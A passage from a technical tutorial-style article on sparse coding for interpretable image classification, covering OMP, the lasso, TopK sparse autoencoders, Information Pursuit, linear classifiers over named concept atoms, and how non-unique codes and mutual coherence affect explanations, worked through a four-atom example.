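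In the four-atom example, a λ of 0.88 or more gives an empty code. Between 0.88 and 0.68 the code contains only "striped animal". It adds "stripes" below 0.68 and "water" below 0.1. With λ = 0.2, the code is 0.5 "striped animal" and 0.3 "stripes". These are the atoms that OMP chose, but both coefficients are smaller than the least-squares values of 0.625 and 0.425. They shrink because the penalty depends on the size of each coefficient and not only on its presence. SpLiCE rescales its reconstruction to length one, which corrects the overall size but leaves "stripes" at 60 per cent of "striped animal", down from 68 per cent with least squares.

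Bhalla and colleagues used penalties of about 0.2 to 0.3 on most datasets, which gave 5 to 20 atoms per image. For large collections, they wrote a solver that handles 1,024 images at once and needs fewer than 1,000 rounds of updates. When they removed the lasso's non-negativity constraint, the reconstructions came slightly closer to the original embeddings, but the selected concepts matched human captions less well, since people rarely write down what a picture does not show. Standard OMP also allows negative coefficients, such as the one marking the snow leopard's lack of a "striped coat".

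### One-pass encoders

OMP and the lasso solve a new problem for every input, whereas training a sparse autoencoder produces one encoder that predicts the code of any input in a single pass. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) describes this as amortised inference, which risks a worse code.

The simplest encoder, ReLU(Ex), relies on an ℓ1 penalty during training to keep the code sparse, so it suffers from the same shrinkage as the lasso. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, notes that the penalty rewards smaller coefficients even when the set of active atoms stays the same. A TopK encoder needs no penalty:

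z = TopK(ReLU(E(x − b) + c))

where b and c are learned offsets and TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A fixed k gives a blank wall as many atoms as a street market. BatchTopK, a variant, keeps the largest entries across a whole batch of inputs during training, so that the number can vary from one input to the next.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses k = 64 by default and starts the encoder matrix E as the transpose of the dictionary. Training then changes the two separately. Before training, with the offsets at zero, the encoder computes the dot product of x with every atom. In the four-atom example with k = 2, it keeps "striped animal" at 0.88 and "stripes" at 0.8. These are again the right atoms, but the stripes in the picture now count twice, once in each atom.

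| Method | "stripes" | "striped animal" | Residual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OMP, two atoms | 0.425 | 0.625 | 0.100 |
| Plain matching pursuit, two steps | 0.272 | 0.880 | 0.227 |
| Non-negative lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.245 |
| TopK encoder before training, k = 2 | 0.800 | 0.880 | 0.575 |

All four methods give the same two names, but with different coefficients. The coefficient for "stripes" is less than a third as large as the one for "striped animal" in the second row and almost as large in the last. A reader who sees only the names would miss this difference, which can affect the prediction because the classifier multiplies its weights by the coefficients.

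Training improves the encoder, but a trained encoder can still give wrong codes. Suppose the encoder is ReLU(Ex) and gives the right codes for pure "stripes" and pure "animal", both of which have a zero for "striped animal". The row of E for "striped animal" must then have a dot product of zero or less with d₁ and with d₂. Since d₃ = 0.6d₁ + 0.8d₂, the row's dot product with d₃ is also zero or less. A picture that is exactly "striped animal" therefore gets a zero for "striped animal". An offset can fix this for inputs of one strength, but then doubling the amount of pure "stripes" or of pure "animal" wrongly activates "striped animal".

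*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves more generally that an encoder made of one linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot recover all the sparse codes, even when they are recoverable in principle. This is because the encoder's outputs before the nonlinearity vary in only as many dimensions as x has, which is fewer than the number of atoms.

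They then measured the loss on artificial data with 16 atoms in 8 dimensions and three atoms active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, the coefficients from iterative sparse coding had a correlation with the true coefficients over 10 per cent higher than those from the other methods. When the dictionary was known, the best results came from starting with the encoder's code and optimising it further for each input.

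O'Neill and colleagues tested whether a more powerful encoder finds features that are harder to interpret. Using activations from GPT-2 Small, an early language model, they compared an ordinary encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer. The larger encoder reconstructed the activations with less error (0.055 against 0.061) and fewer active atoms (31 against 36). GPT-4o then wrote a description of each atom, and a second copy used the description to predict when the atom would be active. The median score was 0.83 for the larger encoder and about 0.6 for the ordinary one. Iterative coding also scored about 0.6, which O'Neill and colleagues attributed to poor tuning. The experiment removes one reason to keep encoders simple, but it does not settle a related concern, that a more powerful encoder might find features the network itself does not use.

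*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) points out another weakness of ordinary TopK encoders. Each atom has its own row in E and its own offset, and a long row or a large offset can put the atom in the top k even if it matches the input poorly. The paper's alternative applies a learned transformation to the input, then uses the same unit-length atoms for both selection and reconstruction. Each coefficient is then the best one for its atom used alone. The paper describes the selection as the first step of non-negative matching pursuit, applied to all atoms at once. The method still doesn't correct for overlap between atoms, because it never updates the residual between selections.

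### Speed and explanation length

OMP compares the residual with the whole dictionary once for every atom it selects, and each step must wait for the previous one to finish. A one-pass encoder makes only one comparison, so it is faster. Few users would notice the difference in speed on one photograph, but it matters when coding a training set of a million photographs or the activations of a language model.

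A compromise that takes little compute is to keep the atoms the encoder selects and refit their coefficients by least squares. In the four-atom example, the untrained TopK encoder selects the same two atoms as OMP, so refitting changes the coefficients from 0.8 for "stripes" and 0.88 for "striped animal" to OMP's 0.425 and 0.625, and reduces the residual's length from 0.575 to 0.1. Refitting cannot replace the atoms if the encoder selects the wrong ones.

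For explanations, OMP has the advantage that the user chooses the length directly by setting k. The first five atoms of a ten-atom code are also the atoms of the five-atom code, so a reader who wants more detail can extend the list without starting again. However, the coefficients change with each refit, and Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for every length. With the lasso, the user sets λ and finds out afterwards how many atoms each image gets, and an atom already in the code can drop out as λ falls.

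A TopK encoder also sets an exact limit on the number of active atoms, but raising that limit after training can increase the error. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that this sometimes happened on image embeddings, because the TopK autoencoders' dictionaries had adapted to sums of exactly k atoms. ReLU autoencoders did not improve with a higher limit, since they had no further active atoms to add. The paper's own design, MP-SAE, is a sparse autoencoder that uses plain matching pursuit as its encoder. Each further atom it added reduced the error or left it unchanged.

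The encoder also affects which dictionary the autoencoder learns. MP-SAE's atoms were more alike overall than those of other autoencoders, but the atoms it selected for the same input were less alike. This is useful in a short explanation, where a near-synonym would add little. But better reconstruction does not guarantee more useful atoms. Noroozi and colleagues cite work on language models in which sequential selection improved reconstruction but not the accuracy of small classifiers trained on the codes.

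### Information Pursuit

The discussion so far has treated OMP as a way to fit a vector. Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that it is also very nearly a strategy for choosing informative questions, although the questions are strange.

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of something, Y, and the other tries to identify it with as few questions as possible. A good question is one whose answer is hard to predict and narrows down Y. Mutual information measures this:

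I(Q; Y) = h(Y) − h(Y | Q)

where h(Y) is the entropy of Y, a measure of uncertainty, and h(Y | Q) is the average uncertainty that remains after the answer to Q. If Y is one of eight equally likely animals, a question that splits them four and four gives 1 bit of information. A question that singles out one animal gives only 0.54 bits on average, because the answer is usually no.

At each step, Information Pursuit selects the question whose answer has the highest mutual information with Y, given the answers so far. It stops when little uncertainty about Y remains, or after a fixed number of questions. Donald Geman and Bruno Jedynak introduced it in 1996 to trace roads in satellite images. Like OMP, it is greedy, and it usually can't guarantee the shortest series of questions.

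The rule is simple, but estimating mutual information for images is difficult. Variational Information Pursuit (V-IP) avoids the estimate by training two networks together. Given the questions and answers so far, the querier chooses the next question and the classifier predicts the class. The querier learns to choose the questions that most improve the classifier's prediction. Training is slow because the networks must handle any history of questions and answers, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of questions.

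### From questions to matching pursuit

To connect OMP with Information Pursuit, Chattopadhyay and colleagues needed random quantities to ask about. Mencattini and colleagues interpret sparse coding probabilistically, describing the ℓ1 objective as a search for the most probable code when noise is Gaussian and small coefficients are more likely beforehand. Making the embedding random in this way, with the embedding as the target and its dot products with the atoms as the answers, would be natural but would not match OMP. Mutual information is an average over all possible embeddings, so the first question would be the same for every picture, whereas OMP's first atom depends on the picture.

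Their solution is to keep x fixed and add a random vector Z, whose entries are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. Z has no preferred direction and nothing to do with the picture. The definitions are:

- the answer to the question for atom d is ⟨d, Z⟩
- the target is ⟨x, Z⟩

If x = 0.8d₁ + 0.5d₂, for example, the answers for d₁ and d₂ determine the target exactly for every Z. The answers for a set of atoms determine the target for every Z only if x is a weighted sum of those atoms. Good questions are therefore atoms that help to reconstruct x.

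The first choice follows from a standard formula. The answer and the target are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Their variances are ‖d‖² and ‖x‖², and their covariance is ⟨d, x⟩. The mutual information of two such variables depends only on their correlation ρ:

I = −½ log(1 − ρ²), with ρ = ⟨d, x⟩ / (‖d‖ ‖x‖)

A question is more informative the further the correlation ρ is from zero, in either direction. Since ρ equals the cosine between the atom d and x, the most informative first question is the atom with the largest absolute cosine. When all atoms have length one, OMP also picks this atom first.

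For later choices, split Z into two parts. The answers so far determine the part of Z that lies in the span of the selected atoms, meaning all the vectors that these atoms can add up to. They reveal nothing about the perpendicular part, which is still Gaussian. All that remains unknown about the target is the dot product of this second part with the residual r. For a new atom d, all that remains unknown is its dot product with d⊥, the component of d perpendicular to the selected atoms. The same formula applies, with r in place of x and d⊥ in place of d. The length of r is the same for every candidate and ⟨d⊥, r⟩ equals ⟨d, r⟩, so the rule becomes:

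select the atom with the largest |⟨d, r⟩| / ‖d⊥‖

OMP uses |⟨d, r⟩| alone. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the version with the division IP-OMP. IP-OMP skips atoms for which d⊥ is zero, because their answers follow from earlier answers.

The other steps of OMP, refitting and stopping, follow too. After the last question, the best prediction of the target is ⟨Dz, Z⟩, where z contains the least-squares coefficients, so the refit is the same as in OMP. The remaining uncertainty is ½ log(2πe‖r‖²), which depends only on the length of the residual r, so stopping when little uncertainty remains means stopping when the residual is short.

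In the four-atom example, both rules select "striped animal" first, which gives 1.42 bits. OMP then scores "stripes" at 0.272 and "animal" at 0.204, so it selects "stripes". IP-OMP divides these scores by the lengths of the new components, 0.8 and 0.6, and gets 0.34 for both. They tie because "striped animal" spans the same plane with either atom, and each gives 1.83 bits. "Water" would give only 0.06 bits if chosen second, but infinitely many if chosen third, because it would then make the prediction of a continuous quantity exact. The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of how much an atom would matter to a person.

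### How much the division matters

Adding an atom and refitting multiplies the squared length of the residual by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation for that step. The atom with the largest |ρ| therefore leaves the shortest residual after the refit. Signal-processing researchers already knew this rule as orthogonal least squares, and several groups had rediscovered it under other names, so IP-OMP is a new derivation of an existing algorithm. OMP differs from IP-OMP by ranking the atoms before the refit.

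Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared the two algorithms on random dictionaries with 256 or 1,024 atoms. They picked a few atoms at random, gave them random coefficients, and tested whether each algorithm could recover the code from the weighted sum. Over 1,000 trials per setting, the success rates were almost identical, and they fell similarly as the codes became less sparse or the number of dimensions shrank. The rates also stayed similar when noise was added.

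A theorem by Charles Soussen and colleagues (2013) supports the comparison. For a given dictionary and a fixed set of s atoms, OMP recovers within s steps every code that uses only these atoms, whatever the coefficients, if and only if IP-OMP does. The theorem covers exact sums without noise. A small set of atoms usually can't reproduce a CLIP embedding exactly, so the two algorithms may still select different atoms for it.

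The simulations are also less reassuring for phrases than for random vectors. Random directions in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so ‖d⊥‖ is about the same for every remaining atom, and dividing by it hardly changes the atoms' ranking. Phrases overlap much more. Chattopadhyay and colleagues mention reports that orthogonal least squares recovers codes better than OMP when atoms are strongly correlated. They chose IP-OMP for their image classifier because of its information-theoretic interpretation, but the overlap between phrases seems a better reason.

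### Informative about the embedding, not the class

IP-OMP only loosely resembles twenty questions. In the game, the questioner doesn't know Y, and each answer affects the next question. IP-OMP uses x in every step, and the answers don't affect which atom it chooses next, because for Gaussian variables the remaining uncertainty doesn't depend on the values observed. The same picture therefore gives the same sequence of atoms for every Z. The answers also don't describe the picture, since ⟨d, Z⟩ for "stripes" is a random number that doesn't indicate whether the picture has stripes.

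More importantly, IP-OMP's target is a projection of the embedding, while V-IP's target is the class. An atom can be highly informative for IP-OMP because it accounts for the background, like the fence in the snow leopard picture, yet be almost useless for classification. So the theorem does not show that the selected atoms are the best evidence for the prediction.

A drawback of V-IP is that its first question is the same for every picture, and later ones depend only on earlier answers and on what was typical in training. IP-OMP can start with whatever is prominent in the picture. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this is why their classifier was more accurate than V-IP when explanations were very short, even though its encoder never uses the class labels.

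The four-atom example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose the task is to tell a striped animal standing in water, (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), from the same animal on dry land, (0.8, 0.5, 0). With two atoms, OMP gives both pictures the same code, 0.625 "striped animal" and 0.425 "stripes", so no classifier that uses this code can tell them apart. A well-trained V-IP querier would select the query about water first.

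## The linear classifier and how its reasons are read

OMP and the lasso select atoms without using the classes, so the link between atoms and classes comes entirely from the linear classifier. As before, its score for class c is

s_c = b_c + Σ_j W_cj z_j

The constant b_c, called the bias, is the same for every image.

### Training on frozen codes

To learn the weights and biases, Chattopadhyay and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy. For an image of class y this is −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax probability of the right class. It is zero when the classifier is certain and correct, and grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Each training image changes the weights in proportion to

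(1 − p_c) z_j for the right class, and −p_c z_j for every other class

During training, an image changes only the weights of its own atoms, because its other coefficients are zero. An atom that the encoder rarely selects gets its weights from a handful of images, and a reader can't tell this from the weights. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also use dropout, setting a random half of the inputs to zero at each training step, which keeps the classifier from relying too heavily on any one atom.

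The codes stay frozen, so training can't change what the atoms represent and make their names inaccurate. Fixed codes also make the cross-entropy convex in W and b, so there are no poor local minima. They make training fast too, with one pass over the codes of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images taking about 17 seconds on a single graphics processor.

### Adding up the contributions

The picture from the four-atom example has the OMP code (0.425, 0, 0.625, 0). Suppose a classifier has to choose between "zebra" and "pier", and both biases are zero.

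| Atom | Coefficient | Weight for "zebra" | Contribution | Weight for "pier" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stripes" | 0.425 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| "animal" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "striped animal" | 0.625 | 2 | 1.25 | −0.5 | −0.31 |
| "water" | 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Score | | | 2.1 | | −0.1 |

The softmax gives "zebra" a probability of e^2.1 / (e^2.1 + e^−0.1), or 0.90. The table is exact apart from rounding, because the score is the sum of the contributions and the bias. The same holds for any linear classifier on named features, including the concept bottleneck model in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026), which splits each class score into signed contributions and a bias.

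But the contributions to one class's score don't show why the classifier chose that class over another. With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between their scores, here 2.2. Each atom's share of this difference is its coefficient times the difference between its weights for the two classes, which gives 0.425 × 1.5 = 0.64 for "stripes" and 0.625 × 2.5 = 1.56 for "striped animal".

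For example, adding 3 to the weight of "stripes" for both classes raises its contribution to "zebra" from 0.85 to 2.13. "Stripes" then looks like the main reason for the prediction, yet the probabilities don't change. Something similar probably happened with the acoustic guitar that the ImageNet model classified as electric. "A guitar case" can add a lot to the score for "electric guitar" without favouring it over "acoustic guitar". *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by showing the weights of two similar classes, such as "orange" and "lemon", in one diagram, so that a reader can see which concepts separate them.

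With 1,000 classes, there are too many pairs to check them all, but the training rule gives single weights some meaning. Each update changes an atom's weights by amounts that add up to zero over all classes, because the class probabilities add up to one. If the weights start near zero, their average over the classes stays near zero, so each weight compares its class with the average class. The tiger weights therefore show what separates tigers from the rest of ImageNet, but not what separates them from leopards.

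### Coefficients and weights that are hard to read

Chattopadhyay and colleagues show each explanation as a pair of bar charts, one for the coefficients and one for the weights of the predicted class. Two of these explanations, with nine atoms each, illustrate most of the difficulties in reading them.

The first is for a photograph of a tiger, which the model classified correctly with a probability of 68.73 per cent. The atoms with positive coefficients include "black and white striped fur", "prey animal" and "a Savannah", and those with negative coefficients include "salty flavor" and "witch". Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the first two positive atoms as characteristics of a tiger, but most tigers are orange, and they are predators. Both phrases would suit a zebra better. "Prey animal" is also among the strongest atoms in the average code of all the tiger test images, so the problem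 isn't limited to this photograph. The photograph doesn't show a savannah, and the suggested explanation is that CLIP associates savannahs with tigers.

The negative coefficients are harder to interpret. A negative coefficient on "witch" means that subtracting some of that atom's vector brought the sum closer to the embedding, which need not have anything to do with witches. The absence of a witch from the picture doesn't explain why this atom was selected, because thousands of other atoms in the dictionary also describe things that are absent. Subtracting a word also isn't the same as negating it in CLIP's space. Bhalla and colleagues put "not" in front of every word in their vocabulary and found that, even after centring, the average cosine between a word and its negation was 0.61, so minus "witch" points away from "not witch" rather than towards it.

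They also showed people the six most important concepts for each of twenty ImageNet pictures. The participants found SpLiCE's concepts, which never have negative coefficients, more relevant to the image and more informative than those of Chattopadhyay and colleagues. The two methods also use different vocabularies, so the signs of the coefficients may not explain the preference.

A negative weight is easier to understand, because more of the atom lowers the class score. Readers have more trouble when they must combine the signs of the coefficient and the weight. In a tiny CIFAR-100 picture of a forest, the atom "two large, compound eyes" had a positive coefficient and a negative weight, so it counted against "forest".

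In the tiger example, Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that the weights and coefficients tended to have the same signs, which makes most contributions positive. This is largely because, in training, every tiger photograph moves the weights for "tiger" in the direction of its own code. If tigers often get a negative coefficient for "witch", the weight becomes negative too. The matching signs show that the photograph has a typical tiger code, but they are not evidence that the atoms are sensible reasons.

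The second explanation is for an aircraft carrier, which the model recognised with a probability of 72.21 per cent. One of the largest coefficients belongs to "originated in Sussex, England", but this atom's weight is very low, so it hardly affects the score directly. There are many such cases. For example, a truck got a positive coefficient for "quadruped", again with a negligible weight.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) replaces the double chart with a single list of the concepts whose multiplied-out contributions are largest, positive or negative. The Sussex atom would probably drop off such a list. The list would then better explain why the model chose "aircraft carrier", but it would hide a sign that the encoder's description of the picture is partly nonsense. An atom with no weight can also affect the prediction indirectly. OMP fits all the selected coefficients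 together, so the other eight would have been different without the Sussex atom.

The contributions don't show when an atom's absence is a reason for the prediction. In the zebra example, "water" has a coefficient of zero, so it contributes nothing. But if its coefficient had been 0.8 and the others had stayed the same, the classifier would have predicted "pier", so the absence of water is a reason for the prediction.

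One way to make absence visible is to measure each coefficient from its average over the training images. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* does this in effect by standardising its concept scores before classification. If the average coefficient of "water" were 0.3, its absence would add 0.3 to the score for "zebra" and subtract 0.6 from the score for "pier". The biases would change to keep the total scores the same. But almost every atom in the dictionary would then contribute to every prediction, so the explanation would no longer be short.

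### Making the weights sparse too

A sparse code limits the number of atoms per picture, but each class still has thousands of weights. Reading only the largest ones can give a misleading picture of how the model recognises tigers in general. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) showed this in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, using ordinary image and text networks, whose last step is also a linear classifier. They measured accuracy using only the features with the largest weights. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 58 with the top ten features per class, and the remaining features on their own still reached 55. When the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive, the top five features did barely better than guessing.

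Their remedy was to retrain the last layer with an elastic net, which adds a penalty to the loss:

λ [ (1 − α)/2 · Σ W_cj² + α · Σ |W_cj| ]

The sum of absolute values drives most weights to exactly zero, as in the lasso. The sum of squares matters when features are near-duplicates. If two atoms are identical, giving one a weight of 2 adds as much to the sum of absolute values as giving each a weight of 1, but it adds twice as much to the sum of squares, so the penalty is lower when the atoms share the weight. Starting with a λ so large that all weights are zero and lowering it step by step produces a series of classifiers from empty to dense, and the developer picks one.

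For ImageNet, about 20 of the 2,048 features per class were enough, with a small loss of accuracy. The sparse classifier that Wong and colleagues examined further classified 72 per cent of images correctly with all its features, 70 per cent with only the top ten per class, and 11 per cent with only the rest, so the top weights were a fair summary of the model.

People could also predict the model's choices better with a sparse layer. Wong and colleagues showed participants five features of an unnamed class and asked which of three images the model would match to it best. Participants were right 63 per cent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 per cent with the dense one; guessing would give 33 per cent. Sparse layers also helped expose spurious features in toxic-comment classifiers.

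The features in these experiments had visualisations but no names. Oikarinen and colleagues combined the elastic net with named concepts, using α = 0.99 and tuning λ until each class had 25 to 35 non-zero weights.

Combining sparse weights with sparse codes shortens explanations further, because an atom contributes only if both its coefficient and its weight are nonzero. But if both are too sparse, an image of an unusual tiger might share no atoms with the class "tiger", and its score would then be just the bias. If an image's nine atoms and a class's 30 weighted atoms were chosen independently from a dictionary of 4,523, they would have an average of 0.06 atoms in common. The real overlap is much larger because training favours atoms that often occur with the class.

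### Decision trees instead of sums

A linear classifier can't represent every rule. Take a class of solo wedding portraits, which should contain a bride or a groom but not both. Let the margin be the score for this class minus the score for "other", and let each atom have a coefficient of 1 when present. Since contributions add up,

margin(both) = margin(bride) + margin(groom) − margin(neither)

If the margin is positive for a bride alone and for a groom alone, and negative when neither is present, then it must be positive when both are present, which is wrong.

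A decision tree over the atoms handles this easily. It applies a series of tests to the coefficients, and each result determines the next test. For the zebra picture, it might test whether "striped animal" is above 0.3 and then whether "water" is above 0.5. The explanation is the path, "striped animal, not much water", which includes the absence of water as a reason.

The weakness of trees is that each question depends on a single coefficient. The code with 0.8 "stripes" and 0.5 "animal" fits the same picture just as well but would fail the first question, whereas a linear classifier can give weight to all three atoms. Because most coefficients are zero, a path through a large tree would also mainly list things the picture doesn't contain. Wan and colleagues (2020) fit a tree to a network's features and label its branches. Wong and colleagues consider this method more involved than a sparse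 linear layer because it needs an existing hierarchy of concepts such as WordNet. For sparse codes, a linear classifier seems the better default unless the task clearly depends on combinations.

### Deleting an atom

An obvious way to test a reason is to delete the atom and see whether the prediction changes. The result depends on what the developer recomputes afterwards. For "striped animal" in the zebra picture, the possibilities are:

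| After the deletion | New code | "Zebra" | "Pier" | Probability of "zebra" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute nothing | 0.425 "stripes" | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Refit the remaining coefficient | 0.8 "stripes" | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.77 |
| Encode the picture again | 0.8 "stripes", 0.5 "animal" | 2.1 | −0.1 | 0.90 |

Deleting the atom without refitting changes each score by exactly the atom's contribution, so it gives no new information. Encoding the picture again without the atom tests whether other atoms can replace it in the prediction. Here, "animal" replaces it completely. Retraining the classifier on codes without the atom tests whether the class can be learned without it.

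Deleting a feature without refitting the classifier helps trace errors. Wong and colleagues found that setting one feature to zero corrected more than 30 per cent of their sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes. People shown the misclassified images said they could see the strongest feature of the wrongly predicted class about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for a random feature.

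It can also remove an ability from a model. Bhalla and colleagues set the coefficients of concepts such as "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in codes for photographs of celebrities. Setting the atoms' weights to zero for every class has the same effect. A linear classifier's accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88 to 59 per cent, while its accuracy at recognising gender fell from 89 to 85. They call this edit surgical, which is mostly accurate. But the result shows only that the existing classifier relied on those atoms, and a retrained one might still detect glasses from traces in other atoms.

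Experiments on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs, suggest that this concern is real. Most of the training pictures show waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, so a classifier can learn the background instead of the bird. When Bhalla and colleagues deleted "bamboo", "forest" and a few related atoms, accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land rose from 48 to 60 per cent, still far below the 97 per cent for landbirds on land.

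Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, compared deleting concepts with and without retraining. Their model scores text concepts with CLIP instead of using sparse codes, but it has the same kind of final layer. Six people marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant to the task. Deleting these lowered accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background from 25.8 to 13.9 per cent, probably because the model had few useful concepts left. Ordinary retraining raised it to only 33.2 per cent. "Bamboo" had replaced "forest" and "tree" among the strongest concepts for landbirds, because the training photographs still linked bird and background and the model could learn that link through other concepts.

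Enouen and Galhotra therefore change the training data as well. Their method, CBDebug, uses the scores of the deleted concepts as a record of each photograph's background. It gives more weight to photographs in which background and class don't match, such as a waterbird on grass, and blends other backgrounds into the typical photographs. This raised accuracy on the hardest combination of class and background to 51.9 per cent on average, although results varied widely between runs.

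### What the arithmetic guarantees

After training, the class scores depend on the input only through the code z, and each score is the sum of its contributions and the bias. Two pictures with the same code therefore get the same scores, even if they look different.

This guarantee would still hold if someone shuffled the atoms' names, so it doesn't show that the names are accurate. It also doesn't rule out leakage, where a coefficient carries information about the class beyond what the atom's name describes.

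An explanation can add up exactly to a classifier's score and still contain poor reasons. A recent method called EZPC is an example. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) project an image and a class name onto thousands of concept directions, multiply the two values for each concept and add up the products to get the class score. They call these explanations faithful by construction. That is correct for EZPC's own scores, but CLIP's scores are different, and EZPC is about 5 points less accurate than CLIP on ImageNet. When they trained EZPC to put much more emphasis on matching CLIP's predictions, accuracy rose slightly but unrelated concepts entered the explanations, even though the products still added up exactly to the score.

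The explanation also guarantees nothing about how the encoder network produced x. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' model classified a CIFAR-100 picture of a cockroach on a blue background as a trout. The code and the weights show that "aquatic animal" was an important reason. They suspect that CLIP processed the blue background as if it were the sea. That is plausible, but the coefficients and weights can't confirm it, because the step from blue background to "aquatic animal" happened inside CLIP.

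## When several sets of atoms fit equally well

Three pairs of atoms reproduce the picture from the four-atom example, (0.8, 0.5, 0.1), equally well, each leaving the residual (0, 0, 0.1). If the weights for "zebra" are again 2 for "stripes", 1 for "animal", 2 for "striped animal" and −1 for "water", all three codes also give the same score.

| Code | Contributions to "zebra" | Score |
|---|---|---|
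| 0.425 "stripes", 0.625 "striped animal" | 0.85 + 1.25 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 "stripes", 0.5 "animal" | 1.6 + 0.5 | 2.1 |
| −0.567 "animal", 1.333 "striped animal" | −0.57 + 2.67 | 2.1 |

"Animal" counts in favour of "zebra" in the second code, counts against it in the third, and is absent from the first. A reader who sees only one of these explanations can't tell that the other two exist.

The codes differ by multiples of 0.6 "stripes" plus 0.8 "animal" minus "striped animal", a combination that adds up to zero. Adding any multiple of it to a code changes the coefficients but not the reconstruction, so there are also infinitely many codes with three atoms.

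IP-OMP can return either the first code or the third, because "stripes" and "animal" tie at its second step. The order of the atoms in the dictionary, or a rounding error, then determines whether the explanation contains "stripes" or a negative amount of "animal".

### When the prediction changes too

The three scores agree because the zebra weights have a special form. Each weight is the dot product of its atom with one fixed vector, v = (2, 1, −1), or w = Dᵀv for short. The score is then

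w · z = v · (Dz)

which depends only on the reconstruction Dz. SpLiCE's zero-shot test works this way, with the embedding of the class name as v.

A classifier trained on codes does not necessarily have weights of this form. Suppose the encoder never selected "striped animal" during training, so that atom's weights for "zebra" and "pier" both stayed at zero. The three codes would then give "zebra" probabilities of 0.65, 0.90 and 0.24, and the third would change the prediction to "pier". The arbitrary choice between codes affects only the explanation when the weights have this form, but otherwise it affects the prediction too.

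With 4,523 atoms in 768 dimensions, a list of 4,523 weights would have to satisfy at least 3,755 separate equations to have the special form, and ordinary training does not enforce them. The problem does not arise if the dictionary has fewer atoms than dimensions and the atoms are independent, because different codes then always give different reconstructions. The 208-atom bird dictionary of Chattopadhyay and colleagues is probably of this kind, although two of its codes could still fit a picture almost equally well.

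### Mutual coherence

The trouble comes from atoms that overlap. Mutual coherence, μ, measures the worst overlap in a dictionary. It is the largest absolute dot product between two different atoms of length one. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, cite a classical result by Donoho and Elad (2003), which guarantees exact recovery when the code is sparse enough and the atoms are distinct enough. In terms of μ, if x = Dz exactly and z has fewer than

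(1 + 1/μ) / 2

atoms, then no other code of x is as short, and both OMP and the ℓ1 method find it.

To prove uniqueness, suppose two different codes with s atoms each give the same x. Their difference h has at most 2s non-zero entries, and Dh = 0. Let h_j be its largest entry in absolute value. The other atoms must cancel h_j d_j, but there are at most 2s − 1 of them, and each has a dot product of at most μ with d_j. So |h_j| ≤ μ(2s − 1)|h_j|, and s must be at least (1 + 1/μ)/2. A code with fewer atoms than this is therefore the only one of its length that gives x.

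In the four-atom dictionary, "animal" and "striped animal" have a dot product of 0.8. The limit is (1 + 1.25)/2, or 1.125, so the guarantee covers only codes with a single atom.

The classical uniqueness guarantee covers only one atom if any pair of atoms has a cosine of a third or more. Covering nine atoms would require every cosine to be below 1/17, or about 0.06. SpLiCE's pruning allowed cosines up to 0.9. Even after centring, a word and its negation had an average cosine of 0.61. A dictionary of phrases that includes both "spotted or striped fur" and "a striped coat" almost certainly contains a pair with a cosine well above a third, so the classical theory gives no assurance about the explanations that people read.

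Those explanations may still be right, because the guarantee is very conservative. A single pair of synonyms sets μ for the whole dictionary, even if the other atoms are nearly perpendicular. Choi and colleagues ran simulations with 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions and about 60 active atoms per input. The guarantee would cover only roughly three active atoms per input, yet their method recovered both the dictionary and the coefficients almost perfectly.

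Recovery also tends to decline gradually as more atoms are active. In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators* (2025), the dictionary consisted of ten wave patterns and their shifted copies. Different patterns had a coherence of 0.31, which gives a limit of 2.1 active atoms, while copies of the same pattern had a coherence of 0.98, which gives a limit of 1.01. When the number of active atoms was below the limit, the learned patterns had cosines of 0.82 to 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.56 when about five were active at once.

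### Searching along a tree of concepts

HCEP, the method of Nguyen and colleagues, instead forbids most combinations of atoms. It arranges the concepts in a tree and accepts only explanations that follow one path from the root to a leaf, such as animal, mammal, cat. Ordinary sparse coding can select both "animal" and "vehicle" for a picture of a cat.

The atoms come from images. The embedding of a class is the average CLIP embedding of its pictures, and the embedding of a broader category is the average of its children's embeddings. Each atom is then the difference between a category and its parent, except at the top of the tree, where it is the category's own embedding. The embedding of a cat becomes

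cat = animal + (mammal − animal) + (cat − mammal)

so a typical cat picture should have a coefficient near one for each of the three atoms. A single atom "cat" can no longer serve as the whole explanation, since the last atom contains only what distinguishes cats from other mammals. To put such differences into words, Nguyen and colleagues looked up the phrases closest to each one and had GPT-5 summarise them. For the step from "bear" to "polar bear" the result was "thick matte white fur blending with snow", although "white cue ball" was among the phrases.

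The search is a restricted version of OMP:

1. Start at the root, with x as the residual.
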